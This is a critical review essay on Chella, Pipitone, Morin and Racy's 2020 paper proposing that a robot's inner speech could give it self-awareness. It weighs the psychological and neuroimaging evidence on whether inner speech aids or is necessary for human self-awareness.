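# Antonio Chella and Alain Morin on robot self-awareness through inner speech

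## The 2020 paper, its authors and what it claims

Inner speech is talking silently to oneself. Psychologists have argued that it plays a part in planning, memory and self-control, and some think people also come to know themselves through it. In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020) applied the idea about self-knowledge to robots. They designed a robot that describes what it perceives in a sentence, then takes that sentence back in as if someone else had said it. The sentence calls up more facts from memory, the robot forms a new sentence, and the cycle repeats. The researchers expect this loop to give a robot some degree of self-awareness, by which they mean the ability to attend to oneself and take in information about oneself.

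The article appeared in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* on 19 February 2020, and its four authors come from two separate fields. Antonio Chella is a roboticist who directs the RoboticsLab in Palermo and founded the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, according to the University of Palermo's profile *Professor Antonio Chella* (2025). Alain Morin is a psychologist at Mount Royal University in Calgary. His writings on the subject, listed on the bibliography site PhilPeople, go back to a 1990 essay with James Everett that compares inner speech to an internal mirror. Chella and Morin conceived and designed the study. Arianna Pipitone, of Chella's laboratory, devised the computational architecture and ran the experiments on the robot, while Famira Racy, a researcher in Calgary, worked with Morin on the psychology. Morin is the main proponent of the theory he reviews for an audience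 of engineers. The authors tabulate five kinds of evidence for a link between inner speech and self-awareness, and for three of them they cite only work by Morin, Racy and their co-workers.

The robot project began before Chella and Morin's partnership. *Inner speech for a self-conscious robot* (Pipitone, Lanza and colleagues, 2018) had already outlined an architecture for inner speech. Its abstract reappears in the 2020 paper almost word for word, except that "self-consciousness" has become "self-awareness". The 2020 paper's four authors all spoke at *Inner Speech in Humans and Robots*, a workshop in Palermo on 6 June 2019. The next day Chella's group launched RESPECT ("Robot Inner Speech for Trust"), a project with the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Chella and colleagues had submitted their manuscript by late September.

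The 2020 paper is the only one that Chella and Morin have published together. The selected publications on Mount Royal University's page *Alain Morin* run to 2026 and include nothing else by the two of them. The Palermo group continued the work without the Calgary psychologists, for example in Pipitone and Chella's *What robots want?* (2021) and in a recent doctoral thesis supervised by Chella, Corvaia's *Robots' Inner Speech Meets Theories of Emotion*.

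### The ideas the authors borrow from psychology

The authors start by separating two meanings of "awareness". An agent has awareness as experience when it perceives its surroundings and experiences them from within, as images, sensations and thoughts. It has awareness as self-monitoring when it turns its attention inward and takes in facts about itself, such as its emotions, motives or body. The authors pursue self-monitoring and reserve the word "self-awareness" for it. They do not set out to build a robot that feels anything, although they sometimes blur this distinction, as when they write of robots labelling "their mental experiences".

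Psychologists measure self-awareness in people with questionnaires, self-description tasks and counts of first-person pronouns, and they induce it with mirrors, cameras and audiences. Chella and colleagues turn these measures into requirements for a social robot. They argue that it should use first-person pronouns, describe itself and respond to a mirror or a camera. It should also understand that it persists over time, and be able to give its name and age and mention that its birthday is next week. A doll with a voice chip could say the same words, so whether they show self-awareness depends largely on how the robot produces them.

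Psychologists distinguish self-reflection from self-rumination. Self-reflection is curious, non-anxious thought about oneself, and is associated with self-knowledge and self-control. Self-rumination is anxious and repetitive, focuses on the negative, and is associated with depression. Chella, Morin and their colleagues want a robot that reflects, and they call it crucial that the robot stop any rumination as soon as it starts. They expect the architecture to keep ruminative speech in check, but they describe no component that would do this.

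Private speech is speech addressed to oneself but spoken aloud, as young children do when they play or work at a puzzle. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, in their review *Inner Speech* (2015), define inner speech as the experience of language without audible speech, which excludes mental images, bodily sensations and wordless thoughts. The robot has a version of both inner and private speech. It can return a sentence to itself internally, or say it aloud and pick it up through its own hearing, in which case people nearby hear it too.

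The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky saw private speech as a stage on the way to inner speech. First a caregiver talks a child through a task, then the child talks through similar tasks aloud, and eventually the child does so silently. Private speech is most frequent at the age of three or four and has mostly become inner speech by ten, though many adults still mutter when they are searching for something or trying to concentrate. Vygotsky argued that speech changes form as it moves inward, whereas the American behaviourist John B. Watson had thought it only got quieter, first becoming a whisper and then silent. In Vygotsky's account, the grammar shrinks to something like notes because the thinker already knows the topic, and single words take on additional personal meaning. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview", which in inner speech may carry worry, hope and the need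 to prepare.

A second body of theory, from the British psychologist Alan Baddeley, concerns working memory, which keeps information at hand during a task. In 1974 Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has a central executive, which allocates attention, and two subordinate systems. One handles visual and spatial material, and the other, the phonological loop, holds words. Words in the loop's store fade within one or two seconds unless a rehearsal process refreshes them through silent repetition, as when people repeat a telephone number to themselves. The evidence comes largely from interference between tasks. People who must repeat the days of the week aloud while learning a list of words remember fewer of the words, whereas tapping out a spatial pattern disrupts their visual and spatial memory.

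Baddeley's and Vygotsky's accounts fit together less easily than Chella and colleagues' brief treatment suggests. Some psychologists object that the phonological loop works before private speech appears, so inner speech cannot come from private speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough reply that Vygotsky was instead asking how children come to use language to govern themselves, whatever machinery makes the language possible. They also caution that inner speech includes silent rehearsal but is more than that. Chella and colleagues, by contrast, list "phonological loop" among the synonyms of inner speech. This slip matters for their argument because someone who repeats a shopping list uses the loop without learning anything about herself. The robot's circuit comes from Baddeley, but the reasons for hoping it will do more than store words come from Vygotsky and Morin. The robot does not go through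 anything like Vygotsky's sequence, since its designers supply its vocabulary and grammar.

### What a self-aware robot would be good for

Chella and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting a self-aware robot. They argue that a robot that monitors itself can regulate itself and will cope better with unforeseen changes in its surroundings. They support this with an evolutionary analogy from the philosopher Peter Carruthers and colleagues, who hold that organisms evolved self-knowledge because it helped them manage their own mental lives. The benefit is plausible, but it does not obviously require speech. Chella and colleagues review a robot called Kuzma-II, which tracks how well its modules recognise incoming information and generates a new module when the quality is poor. This self-monitoring is useful, and language plays no part in it as they describe it.

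They also expect a self-aware robot to cooperate better, relying on the view that people understand others by imagining what they themselves would experience in the same situation. If that is right, self-awareness has to come before theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others, and a robot with both could work more smoothly with people and other machines. The authors concede that the operations needed for an artificial theory of mind "remain elusive at present".

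Trust is the benefit most closely tied to speech. If the robot reasons aloud, a person working beside it can follow each step and, in the paper's phrase, "assign the correct level of trust" to what it does. The paper adds that self-directed speech would increase trust by making the robot seem more human. A later article from Palermo, *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021), explains that people can make two mistakes with a machine, relying on it for things it cannot do or refusing to use it when it would help. Hearing the robot's reasoning may correct both mistakes, but this effect could conflict with that of a human-like manner, which may raise trust whether or not it is deserved. In 2020 all this was conjecture, and in April 2021 Geraci and colleagues wrote that no study had yet tested the effect on trust. The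 dblp bibliography lists a 2024 study of the question by the same group, *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*.

### Earlier machines that heard themselves

Re-entry, or feeding a system's own language output back to it as input, was by then an established technique in simulations. Luc Steels described using it to help artificial agents develop grammar in *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* (2003). His agents easily settled on a shared vocabulary by playing communication games, but they did not develop grammar until he let each speaker run its own sentences through its own system for understanding. For example, an agent that can say only "push red block green block" finds two possible meanings when it hears this again, since either block might have done the pushing, so it adds a marker to show which one did. A population of such agents evolved a shared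 system of case markings, which show who did what to whom.

Clowes and Morse, in *Scaffolding Cognition with Words* (2005), used re-entry to steer behaviour. Their simulated agents received a one-word command and had to find an object on a screen and carry it up, down, left or right. Some agents could hear their own words, and these learned to perform well in far fewer generations of simulated evolution than agents that could not. To test whether the loop helped only by storing information, Clowes and Morse gave extra memory to the agents that could not hear themselves, but it made little difference. In one version the agents could switch their own hearing on and off. They typically left it off in early generations and on in later ones, presumably because the words were noise until the agents had learned to act on them.

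In *Talking to Oneself as a Selective Pressure for the Emergence of Language* (2006), Mirolli and Parisi described an effect of naming on perception. They trained a small neural network to respond to four kinds of objects and name them, then examined the activity patterns the objects produced inside it. When a name accompanied an object, the patterns for objects of the same kind were closer together and those for different kinds were further apart. The effect was much the same whether the name came from outside, from the network's own audible output or from an internal signal alone.

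The simulations provide reasonable evidence that re-entry can improve what a system does, but they provide much less evidence about self-awareness. The closest any of them comes to self-knowledge is in Steels's experiment, where a speaker discovers a flaw in its own sentence and improves the sentence. Steels thought that an inner voice could help to build a model of the self, but he considered building a significant one far beyond the AI of the time and left open whether robots would ever have first-person experience. Clowes (2007), in *A self-regulation model of inner speech*, complained that Steels had made inner speech too much of a grammar checker and gave it a broader role in structuring activity. Domenico Parisi, who also spoke at the Palermo workshop, raised a more basic difficulty there. He argued that the robots of the day could not be said to talk at all, to themselves or to anyone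 else, because they did not understand the sounds they made.

Chella and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, "no other robot system employed inner or private speech, as described" in their article. The qualification "as described" matters because Steels had already worked with robotic heads and re-entrant language. Chella and colleagues add to this work a loop inside a full cognitive architecture, a fixed plan of modules for perception, memory and action and of how information passes between them. As Geraci and colleagues explain, the robot extends a re-entering word by combining it with what it has in long-term memory, rather than merely repeating it. Chella and Morin's aim of robot self-awareness is also new, at least for a re-entry system on a humanoid robot. Earlier researchers wanted better grammar, behaviour or categories.

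### How much the authors claim

The article claims more in some places than in others, so readers can easily come away with different impressions of what its authors think they have achieved.

Their most cautious claim is that inner speech is known to "importantly participate in the development and maintenance of human ...", and Morin has proposed four mechanisms by which it might do so. They also believe that self-awareness has other sources, which is consistent with this claim. But in the same sentence they conclude that self-talk is "an essential behavioral capability of robot self-awareness", which does not follow. Inner speech may help people become self-aware without being essential even to them, and a machine might become self-aware in some other way.

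The authors make a stronger claim about the robot they built. They credit it with "a simple form of self-awareness" after it watches its own arm pick up an apple and produces sentences such as "I grasp apple". The word "simple" is open to interpretation. If self-awareness means only that a system registers and represents information about itself, many machines that never form a sentence would also qualify.

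The authors make their boldest claim in the conclusion, where they anticipate that the components of their architecture, "as well as several others", will "replicate self-awareness via inner speech in robots". They leave the empirical test of this forecast to later work. The forecast also fits poorly with their discussion a few pages earlier, where they say that "full-blown human-like self-awareness" would need further abilities, including mental imagery, comparison with others and thought about the future. They admit that nobody yet knows how to implement mental imagery in a robot.

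Whether to accept the stronger claims depends on two questions. The first is whether people become self-aware by talking to themselves or merely put into words some of what they already know about themselves. The second is whether a robot becomes aware of itself when its sentences about its own arm come back to it as input, or only has more sentences to process.

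## How talking to oneself could produce self-awareness

In 1972 Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund proposed that attention can point outward, at the surroundings, or inward, at oneself. When experimenters used mirrors to turn attention inward, for example, college students cheated less on a test, and children told to take one Halloween candy were more likely to obey. But attention alone does not explain how someone arrives at a belief such as "I am impatient", and Morin's theory began with that question. Morin and Everett (1990), in *Inner Speech as a Mediator of Self-Awareness, Self-Consciousness, and Self-Knowledge*, argued that some further process must interpret, classify and store what a person notices. They thought this process was often inner speech, so that reflecting on oneself usually means talking to oneself about oneself.

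Suppose a woman does something that surprises her. She asks herself what she just did, remembers doing the same thing in similar situations, and concludes that she has a certain trait. The conclusion becomes part of her self-concept, the organised picture she has of herself. Morin and Everett also revisited the mirror experiments and suggested what the participants might have been saying silently, such as a student's "this would be cheating". These reconstructions are plausible, but a student could also feel watched without saying anything, and Morin and Everett acknowledged that nobody had yet tested their hypothesis.

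### How strong the claim has been

Morin and Everett called inner speech "an effective, if not indispensable, tool" for forming a self-concept, but they did not think that all self-awareness needed it. An anxious student giving a talk can feel his face turn red and know that his nervousness is showing without telling himself so. They made the same exception for gestures, physical features and bodily states, but thought that most beliefs, attitudes and personality traits could hardly become conscious without words.

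Twelve years later Morin dropped the exceptions. In a conference poster, *On the importance of inner speech for self-awareness* (2002), he concluded that "genuine consciousness", by which he meant self-awareness, is impossible without language. One of his arguments was that thinking about other minds requires both self-awareness and language, so self-awareness must require language too. This does not follow, just as the fact that running a restaurant requires both someone who can cook and a licence does not mean that cooking requires a licence.

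Morin had weakened his claim by 2007, when he denied in *Language and self-awareness* that his view rules out self-awareness without language. He wrote that people can be aware of a pain without talking to themselves about it, but bring it "fully" to consciousness only by labelling it. In *Inner Speech and Consciousness* (2009) he wrote that self-awareness without inner speech remains "relatively primitive, vague, and unelaborated", and in *Self-Awareness Part 2* (2011) that it relies on inner speech "at least partially". The claim has not weakened steadily, however. Morin's 2018 chapter, *The Self-Reflective Functions of Inner Speech*, revisits an account he published in 2005, and its abstract mentions only "possible ways" in which inner speech and self-reflection are connected. But Langland-Hassan and Vicente (2018), in their introduction to the volume containing it, *Inner Speech: New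 Voices*, report that one of the chapter's central claims is that people cannot make the self an object of thought without inner speech.

The milder versions depend heavily on the word "fully". A reader who commented below the 2007 article suggested that labelling an experience merely makes it available for verbal description, which is true but close to a tautology. For the theory to go beyond this, putting a state into words must also help people in some other way, such as letting them notice more about themselves or correct their mistakes. Morin's four mechanisms are meant to explain how. All four appear in outline on the 2002 poster, and Chella and colleagues give each a robot version.

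### Four ways that talking might help

People learn about themselves partly from what others tell them, as the American sociologist Charles Cooley argued in 1902. Inner speech lets them repeat these remarks and dispute them. In an example from Chella and colleagues, someone who has heard "you are always late" silently replies that she isn't, because she was on time for the dentist last Wednesday. The philosopher George Herbert Mead added that people imagine how others see them, as when they justify their behaviour in their heads to an absent critic. Chella and colleagues suggest that a robot could catalogue what people say about it, compare this with what it has stored about itself, and use speech to state its conclusions.

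Words matter here because the remarks arrive in words, and because words can express generalizations that a picture could not easily convey. An image of oneself arriving late shows a single occasion, whereas "always late" is a general claim that one punctual visit to the dentist refutes. But the refutation comes from remembering the visit, and the robot in this proposal would make its comparison before it spoke. Speech would contribute to the robot's self-knowledge only if the spoken conclusion came back and prompted a further check.

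Morin also treats the self as a problem to solve. Chella and colleagues describe five steps in solving it. A person defines the problem ("What did I do?"), chooses an approach, such as recalling everything in detail, and works through it ("The first thing I did was X"). She also encourages herself when she makes progress and tells herself to ignore what is irrelevant. They write that a robot could, in theory, do the same and so solve problems about itself more effectively. They support this idea by claiming that inner speech helps with problem-solving in general. Morin's 2009 review, however, describes the evidence on whether self-talk improves performance as contradictory, with private speech likely to interfere when a task is too difficult for a child. The same could apply to understanding oneself, which may often be difficult.

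Anyone who asks "What did I do?" is also already attending to herself. Chella and colleagues even write that the five steps are self-awareness processes "by definition", in which case they cannot explain how self-awareness starts. Morin and Everett came close to conceding this in 1990, when they thought it impossible to know whether people talk about themselves because they are self-attentive or the other way round. They suggested that inner speech might at least prolong self-focus, which seems the right answer. A mirror, a stare or a surprising mistake can turn attention inward for a moment, and a question can keep it there, even when the subject is unpleasant. But then a robot would need something other than speech to turn its attention to itself first.

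Morin's argument from distance rests on the principle, which Chella and colleagues call undeniable, that observation requires a distance between the observer and the thing observed. Someone who is simply sad is too immersed in the sadness to perceive it properly. Once she tells herself "I feel sad", she has a sentence about the emotion as well as the emotion itself, and she can use the sentence to observe the emotion. A robot could likewise use language to "externalize" its observations of itself and add them to its database.

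Words are not the only way to get this distance. The same article later gives the example of someone who pictures herself relaxing at the beach, sees that she is smiling, and infers that she is content. The blushing student seems to manage without words or pictures. Words may still work better for states that are hard to picture, such as a doubt about a friend's honesty, but that would only make them more convenient.

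Another difficulty with the example "I feel sad" is its pronoun. Chella and colleagues report that psychologists get people to examine themselves from a distance by having them use their own names, and without distance by having them use first-person pronouns. By that measure, "I feel sad" should not give the speaker any distance from the sadness. Morin could reply that "distance" has two meanings, and that any sentence about an emotion is separate from the emotion, whichever pronoun it contains. That is true, but this separation doesn't necessarily help anyone examine the emotion better.

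Vocabulary is the last of the four mechanisms. Someone who says "I feel angry" learns only that she is angry. If she adds, "actually, I also feel disappointed and possibly sad", she is likely to understand her state better. Chella and colleagues argue that robots could label their own states and behaviours in the same way. One objection is that a person must notice a feeling before she can label it. She must already sense that "angry" leaves something out to find it incomplete. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Inner Speech* (2023), the philosopher Marta Jorba holds that an emotion can invite a label much as a cup invites grasping, which suggests that a person feels the emotion before finding the word for it.

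But Morin has a good reply, because noticing comes in degrees. At first the woman may notice only that something is wrong. She tries the word "disappointed", which makes her ask what she had been hoping for, and she remembers a promise that a friend broke. She had to feel something before she could choose the word, but choosing it led her to notice something she had missed.

Words can also mislead people. In a 2007 article, Morin imagines someone with a stomach ache who recalls skipping breakfast, then missing the gym, and decides "I'm getting lazy". She has little evidence for this and might equally be overworked, but the judgment may become a more or less permanent part of her self-concept. Butler (2013), in *The internal monologue*, observes that some inner statements are self-fulfilling, while others mislead people about their own minds. Even an accurate description can do harm, since,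 as Morin notes, describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. A robot that stored every label it gave itself would need a way to find out which ones were wrong.

### Whether the words come too late

Philosophers have had a similar debate about how people know their own thoughts. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Andy Clark holds that a sentence puts a thought into a stable form, independent of particular sights and sounds, so that the thinker can check her reasoning. José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that people can consciously examine a thought only through a sentence that could express it. Peter Carruthers holds that thoughts themselves are always unconscious. In his view, people work out what they think by interpreting their inner speech along with other clues, much as they interpret other people, and they often get it wrong.

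These views would give inner speech a large part in self-knowledge, but critics reply that people do not usually need to listen to themselves to know what they are thinking. Johannes Roessler argues that a person knows what she is thinking in the way she knows what she is doing. The distance that Morin regards as an advantage looks like a defect to him. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique extend the objection about labelling to thoughts, arguing that sentences are too ambiguous to reveal them. "Jane's cup is full" leaves open whether Jane owns the cup and what it is full of, and it is unclear how hearing the sentence inwardly could settle what the thinker meant.

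Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, test Bermúdez's view against experiments. In one, children aged two and a half to four and a half answered memory questions, then showed how sure they were by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character. They could also ask for a cue when they thought they had made a mistake. Bernués and Jorba argue that these children were consciously judging their own certainty, although inner speech develops only at about six or seven. They admit that the children might have been talking to themselves aloud. An older experiment avoids this problem. Adults who had to keep repeating a counting sequence aloud, which blocks silent rehearsal, judged the validity of logical inferences as accurately as other participants, and faster. However, the inferences were about triangles and colours, not about the participants themselves.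 The two experiments make it hard to believe that all conscious reflection needs inner speech, and so count against Morin's conclusion of 2002. They do not count against his milder claims, and Bernués and Jorba accept that inner speech can assist reflection.

Morin's best defence is to give up the claim that all self-awareness depends on words. The linguist Hélène Lœvenbruck, in *Is our inner voice our conscience?*, distinguishes minimal self-awareness, which consists of perceptual experience and seems to exist in infants, from an elaborate kind that lasts through time and that people build with words and grammar. Morin can accept that people notice a blush, a pain or a bad mood without words, and say that inner speech helps to turn such moments into lasting self-knowledge. He is most convincing about character traits. A person can't simply feel that she is punctual. She has to recall a number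 of appointments and generalise from them, and a sentence such as "I'm always on time" makes that conclusion easier to draw, test and remember.

An opponent can still say that the woman needs only the concept of punctuality, not the word. Chella and colleagues lend this objection some support by appealing to Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thought has a language-like structure. Fodor's language of thought is distinct from English and every other language people speak. If Fodor is right, the woman could reach her conclusion in the language of thought and use English only to express it. Inner speech might still help her hold on to the conclusion and examine it, so Morin's case that inner speech is useful is much stronger than his case that it is necessary.

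### What inner speech leaves out

Morin has never said that inner speech alone is enough for self-awareness. Morin and Everett already recognised that people learn about themselves from others, mirrors and cameras as well as by introspection, which may use images as well as words. Chella and colleagues accordingly list three sources of self-awareness: the self, the physical world and the social environment. They say that their architecture contains only "some simplified elements" of these, and discuss the four abilities it still lacks.

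One source of self-awareness is social comparison. A man who sees that most of his colleagues leave work before he does may conclude that he is hardworking. People often choose comparisons that protect their self-esteem. Chella and Morin point out that computers on the internet could in theory "see" others and compare themselves with them, but a robot cannot learn from a connection alone which machines it resembles or which differences matter. Another source is mental imagery, which would allow a robot to see itself as others see it.

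Thinking about the future includes imagining events, estimating how likely they are, setting goals and planning. People build these thoughts from memories. Someone considering moving house, for example, draws on how long earlier moves took and what they cost. Chella and colleagues say that their architecture already has the "fundamental ingredient" because it includes a long-term memory for past episodes. But they also say that people recombine memories into scenes that have not happened, and they describe no component that does this.

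Theory of mind is the hardest of the four to place because Chella and colleagues treat self-awareness as a prerequisite for it, but also list it among the requirements for full self-awareness. The two abilities might develop together, each improving the other, which would fit Mead's idea that people come to know themselves by imagining how others see them. Until someone builds an artificial theory of mind, though, a robot could use only Cooley's part of the social mechanism. It could repeat and check what people say about it, but it could not work out what they think but don't say.

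## Whether human self-awareness depends on inner speech

Inner speech could be related to self-awareness in three ways. It might merely accompany self-awareness without contributing to it. It might aid self-awareness, so that people learn more about themselves when they put things into words. Or it might be necessary, in which case nobody without inner speech could be self-aware. The plan for the robot depends on inner speech at least aiding self-awareness, since there would be little point in giving a robot inner speech if it were only a by-product.

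Chella and colleagues summarise the evidence in a table of five findings. People who score high on questionnaires about inner speech tend to score high on those about self-awareness. Losing inner speech through brain injury impairs self-awareness. The left inferior frontal gyrus (LIFG), a brain area active in inner speech, is also active when people think about themselves. Inner speech helps people notice that their minds have wandered. When people list what they say to themselves, much of it is about themselves. Chella and colleagues present these findings as evidence of a "connection", which could mean any of the three claims.

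### Brain activity during thought about oneself

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for inner speech without asking people about it. The left inferior frontal gyrus (LIFG) becomes active when people silently articulate words, and damage to it disrupts inner speech. Morin and Michaud (2007), in *Self-awareness and the left inferior frontal gyrus*, reasoned that if the area is often active when people think about themselves, they are probably talking to themselves as they do so. They collected 59 studies that had scanned people during tasks such as recognising their own faces, judging their own personalities or recalling their past. They also included studies of people at rest, who tend to think about themselves. They predicted that more than half the studies would report LIFG activity, and 33 of them (55.9%) did.

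The difference between two kinds of study is more informative than that total. LIFG activity appeared in only 20% of the 15 studies in which people perceived themselves, for example by recognising their own faces or sensing that they had caused a movement, but in 68% of the 44 studies of what Morin and Michaud call conceptual information, such as traits, emotions and memories. They had predicted this difference, reasoning that people can see their own faces but have to represent their traits in some other way, probably in words.

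Their prediction about the total was much looser. They wrote that a figure such as 10% would have counted against their hypothesis, and that they did not expect one such as 90% because people also use mental images. A wide range of results would therefore have been consistent with the hypothesis. Morin's theory is most convincing for personality traits, but only 7 of the 14 studies of traits reported LIFG activity, compared with 9 of the 12 on autobiographical memory. Even studies that used practically the same task differed in whether they found it. Morin and Michaud wondered whether the shorter scans had left people too little time to reflect, but the length of the scan made no difference.

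A bigger problem is that the LIFG also contributes to working memory, to the control of thought and action, and to choosing between competing alternatives. Morin and Michaud list these functions and assert that none of the tasks they reviewed engages them. This is hard to accept, because deciding whether "good-looking" describes oneself seems to involve choosing between alternatives, and recalling last summer in detail seems to require working memory. The adjective tasks also required people to read words, while the face tasks showed them pictures, which might account for some of the difference between conceptual and perceptual tasks.

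Morin and Michaud did not examine the comparison tasks in these studies, which were unrelated to the self. They acknowledged that the LIFG is active in such tasks too, so their review cannot show that people use it more when thinking about themselves than when thinking about the capital of France. The comparison tasks could also have hidden evidence in their favour, because imaging studies usually report how much more activity there is in one task than in another. If people talked to themselves during both, the inner speech would have cancelled out.

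Chella and colleagues cite a later review, by Morin and Hamper, which again found more activity in conceptual tasks than in perceptual ones. The contrast may well be real, but imaging of this kind could at best show that people talk to themselves while they reflect, not whether the talking helps. Morin wrote in his 2007 article on the website edited by Baars that there was "not much" empirical support for his hypothesis.

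### What people report about their inner speech

Racy, Morin and Duhnych asked people to write down what they say to themselves. The most common topics included negative emotions, planning, solving problems and motivating oneself. They used the answers to create the General Inner Speech Questionnaire, a 57-item measure of how often people talk to themselves about such things. The answers show that inner speech is often about the speaker, but because participants were asked only about inner speech, they cannot show how much people reflect on themselves without words.

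Other researchers have compared scores on questionnaires like this one with scores on questionnaires about the self. *A Systematic Review of Relationships Between Self-Directed Speech and Self-Processes* (2026), posted as a preprint in July, reviews 15 such studies, all of university students. It closely matches *The voice inside your head and self* (Sterling, 2026), a master's thesis that Morin co-supervised. Most of the correlations between self-directed speech and either self-reflection or self-rumination fall between .12 and .40, though a few are close to zero. The highest correlation with self-consciousness, the general tendency to think about oneself, is .52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so .52 means about 27% and .30 only 9%.

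Some of the higher correlations may be due in large part to the wording of the questionnaires. Uttl and colleagues compared three measures of self-directed speech with the same measure of self-reflection in 380 people. The correlation was .12 for a questionnaire about talking through tasks such as proofreading, .26 for a broader measure of self-talk, and .40 for the Inner Speech Scale. One item on the Inner Speech Scale is "Inner conversations help me to understand myself better". People who agree with that are already reporting that they reflect on themselves, so they are likely to agree with "I love analyzing why I do things" on the self-reflection questionnaire too.

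Another result bears on Morin's idea that people understand their states better by labelling them. Among 342 young adults, the tendency to describe one's experiences in words had almost no relationship with any of four kinds of self-talk (correlations between −.06 and .12). The reviewers had expected stronger correlations and call the result "somewhat surprising". That understates the problem, because inner speech is supposed to help people put their experiences into words. People who are good at describing their feelings may not need to do it often, but if so, the amount of inner speech is a poor guide to how well it works. Sterling similarly concludes that the tone and function of self-talk predict more than its frequency.

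The results on self-concept clarity, the degree to which people have a definite and stable idea of who they are, are harder still to interpret. Frequent self-talkers tend to have a less clear self-concept, with correlations mostly between −.17 and −.37, though one might expect the opposite if inner speech builds the self-concept. The reviewers had predicted this result, arguing that people who already know who they are have less need to talk about it. That is reasonable, but the result adds little support to a theory that could have accommodated either outcome. *Further evidence for the cognitive disruption and self-talk frequency hypothesis*, a 2026 study, also takes the self-concept to influence self-talk, on the grounds that people with a clear self-concept have their thinking disrupted less often and so have less occasion to talk to themselves.

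There is also a simpler explanation for the positive correlations. People who pay more attention to themselves will probably notice more of their inner speech, and so report more of it even if they have no more than anyone else. The reviewers accept that the studies don't establish causation and call for experiments and for research that follows people over time.

### Whether inner speech is a by-product

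Verhaeghen and Mirabito (2021), in *When you are talking to yourself, is anybody listening?*, used a larger set of measures. They surveyed 433 adults about their inner speech, self-awareness, and several outcomes, including self-compassion, wisdom and psychological wellbeing. Self-awareness was more consistently related to the self-regulation outcomes than inner speech was. Inner speech was associated with better self-regulation only when people used it to direct their memory and attention, or to evaluate or motivate themselves. Apart from these two uses, they concluded, inner speech is easiest to understand as an "epiphenomenon", something that occurs alongside mental activity without influencing it.

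In *Inner speech does not represent an epiphenomenon*, Morin (2022) objected to nearly every measure they had used. He argued that one of their two inner speech questionnaires has nothing to do with self-regulation and the other has nothing to do with self-awareness. He added that they had mostly measured mindfulness instead of self-awareness, and that self-compassion is only loosely related to self-regulation. He wrote that they would have obtained different results with established measures.

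He had a point about self-compassion, since people can be kind to themselves and still fail to do what they planned. The rest of the objection is weaker now. The 2026 review includes both of the inner speech questionnaires he criticised and treats mindfulness as one of the processes by which people relate to themselves. It also reports a study in which Racy and Morin gave 227 students an established measure, the Self-Regulation Questionnaire. Scores correlated at −.05 with the General Inner Speech Questionnaire and between −.16 and .21 with four kinds of self-talk. The reviewers had expected much stronger positive relationships. They suggest that only some of the items on the inner speech questionnaire concern self-regulation, which may be right, but the result is close to what Verhaeghen and Mirabito would have predicted.

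In their reply, *The curious incident of inner speech in self-regulation*, Verhaeghen and Mirabito (2022) pointed out that they had found the same correlations as other researchers, but no evidence that habitual inner speech affects self-regulation through an intermediate step. They also accepted that inner speech can influence the control of thought and action in particular circumstances, including during childhood. They proposed an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides would design a study together so that neither could later blame the measures.

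"Epiphenomenon" is still too strong a word for what they found. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether inner speech has effects. Most of the outcomes they measured were also things that self-awareness might lead to, such as wisdom. Even if inner speech had no influence on those, it could still help people become self-aware.

### People who lose their inner voice or report having none

If inner speech is necessary for self-awareness, people without it should lack self-awareness. The only evidence for this in the 2020 paper's table is one patient, the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who had a stroke in the left side of her brain in 1996 and later wrote about it. In a 2009 case study, Morin used her account to argue that losing inner speech had damaged her self-awareness. The title of a published commentary on his paper, *Self-awareness without inner speech*, gives the opposing view.

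A stroke severe enough to silence inner speech probably impairs other abilities too, so Taylor's case cannot show what the loss of words alone did. And if she could later describe what it was like to be without words, she must have registered something about her own condition at the time. Morin could answer that she put the description together after her language returned, but then it is weak evidence about what she was or wasn't aware of during the stroke. Morin and Michaud mention Ojemann's observation that conscious experience and inner speech return together in patients with brain damage, but we would expect the same if a recovering brain regained many abilities at once.

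Studying healthy people who report little inner speech avoids this problem. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. They quoted a sentence by Chella and Pipitone as an example of the common assumption that everybody has inner speech. They recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire, and gave both groups four tasks.

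Participants with more inner speech did better on two of the tasks. When recalling five unrelated words in order, they got an average of 4.2 right, compared with 3.7 for those with less inner speech. They were also better at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. When the names had similar spellings, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the other group. These differences disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task. The groups did equally well at switching between addition and subtraction, and at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs. Talking to oneself therefore seems to help people hold on to the sounds of words, which is what the phonological loop does, but people can manage some other tasks without talking to themselves.

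None of the tasks tested self-awareness, so the study does not refute Morin, but one of its questionnaire results suggests a way to test his view. The people with less inner speech were much less likely to rehearse future conversations or go back over past ones. Morin thinks people learn about themselves partly through such imagined exchanges, so he should expect this group to know themselves less well.

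Morin responded in Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*. He noted that critics had described the participants as having reduced inner speech rather than none, and suggested that people who report none may have it without noticing, or may mistake it for images or sensations. He argued that a real absence should cause serious difficulties with planning, memory, self-control and labelling emotions. Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants show no obvious sign of such serious difficulties, and fifteen people in each group had at least a bachelor's degree. But a degree is a crude measure, and most of these people probably had some inner speech.

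Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, also concluded that Nedergaard and Lupyan had no compelling evidence of people who lack inner speech altogether. That seems right. But Morin's suggestion that people may fail to notice their own inner speech creates two problems. The questionnaires behind the first finding in the table depend on people noticing it. And if someone can talk to herself all day without realising it, her inner speech has not made her aware that she is doing so.

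He proposes to settle the matter by scanning people who report no inner speech and looking for activity in the LIFG. Finding none would support their reports. Finding activity would be much less informative, because one of the area's other functions could explain it.

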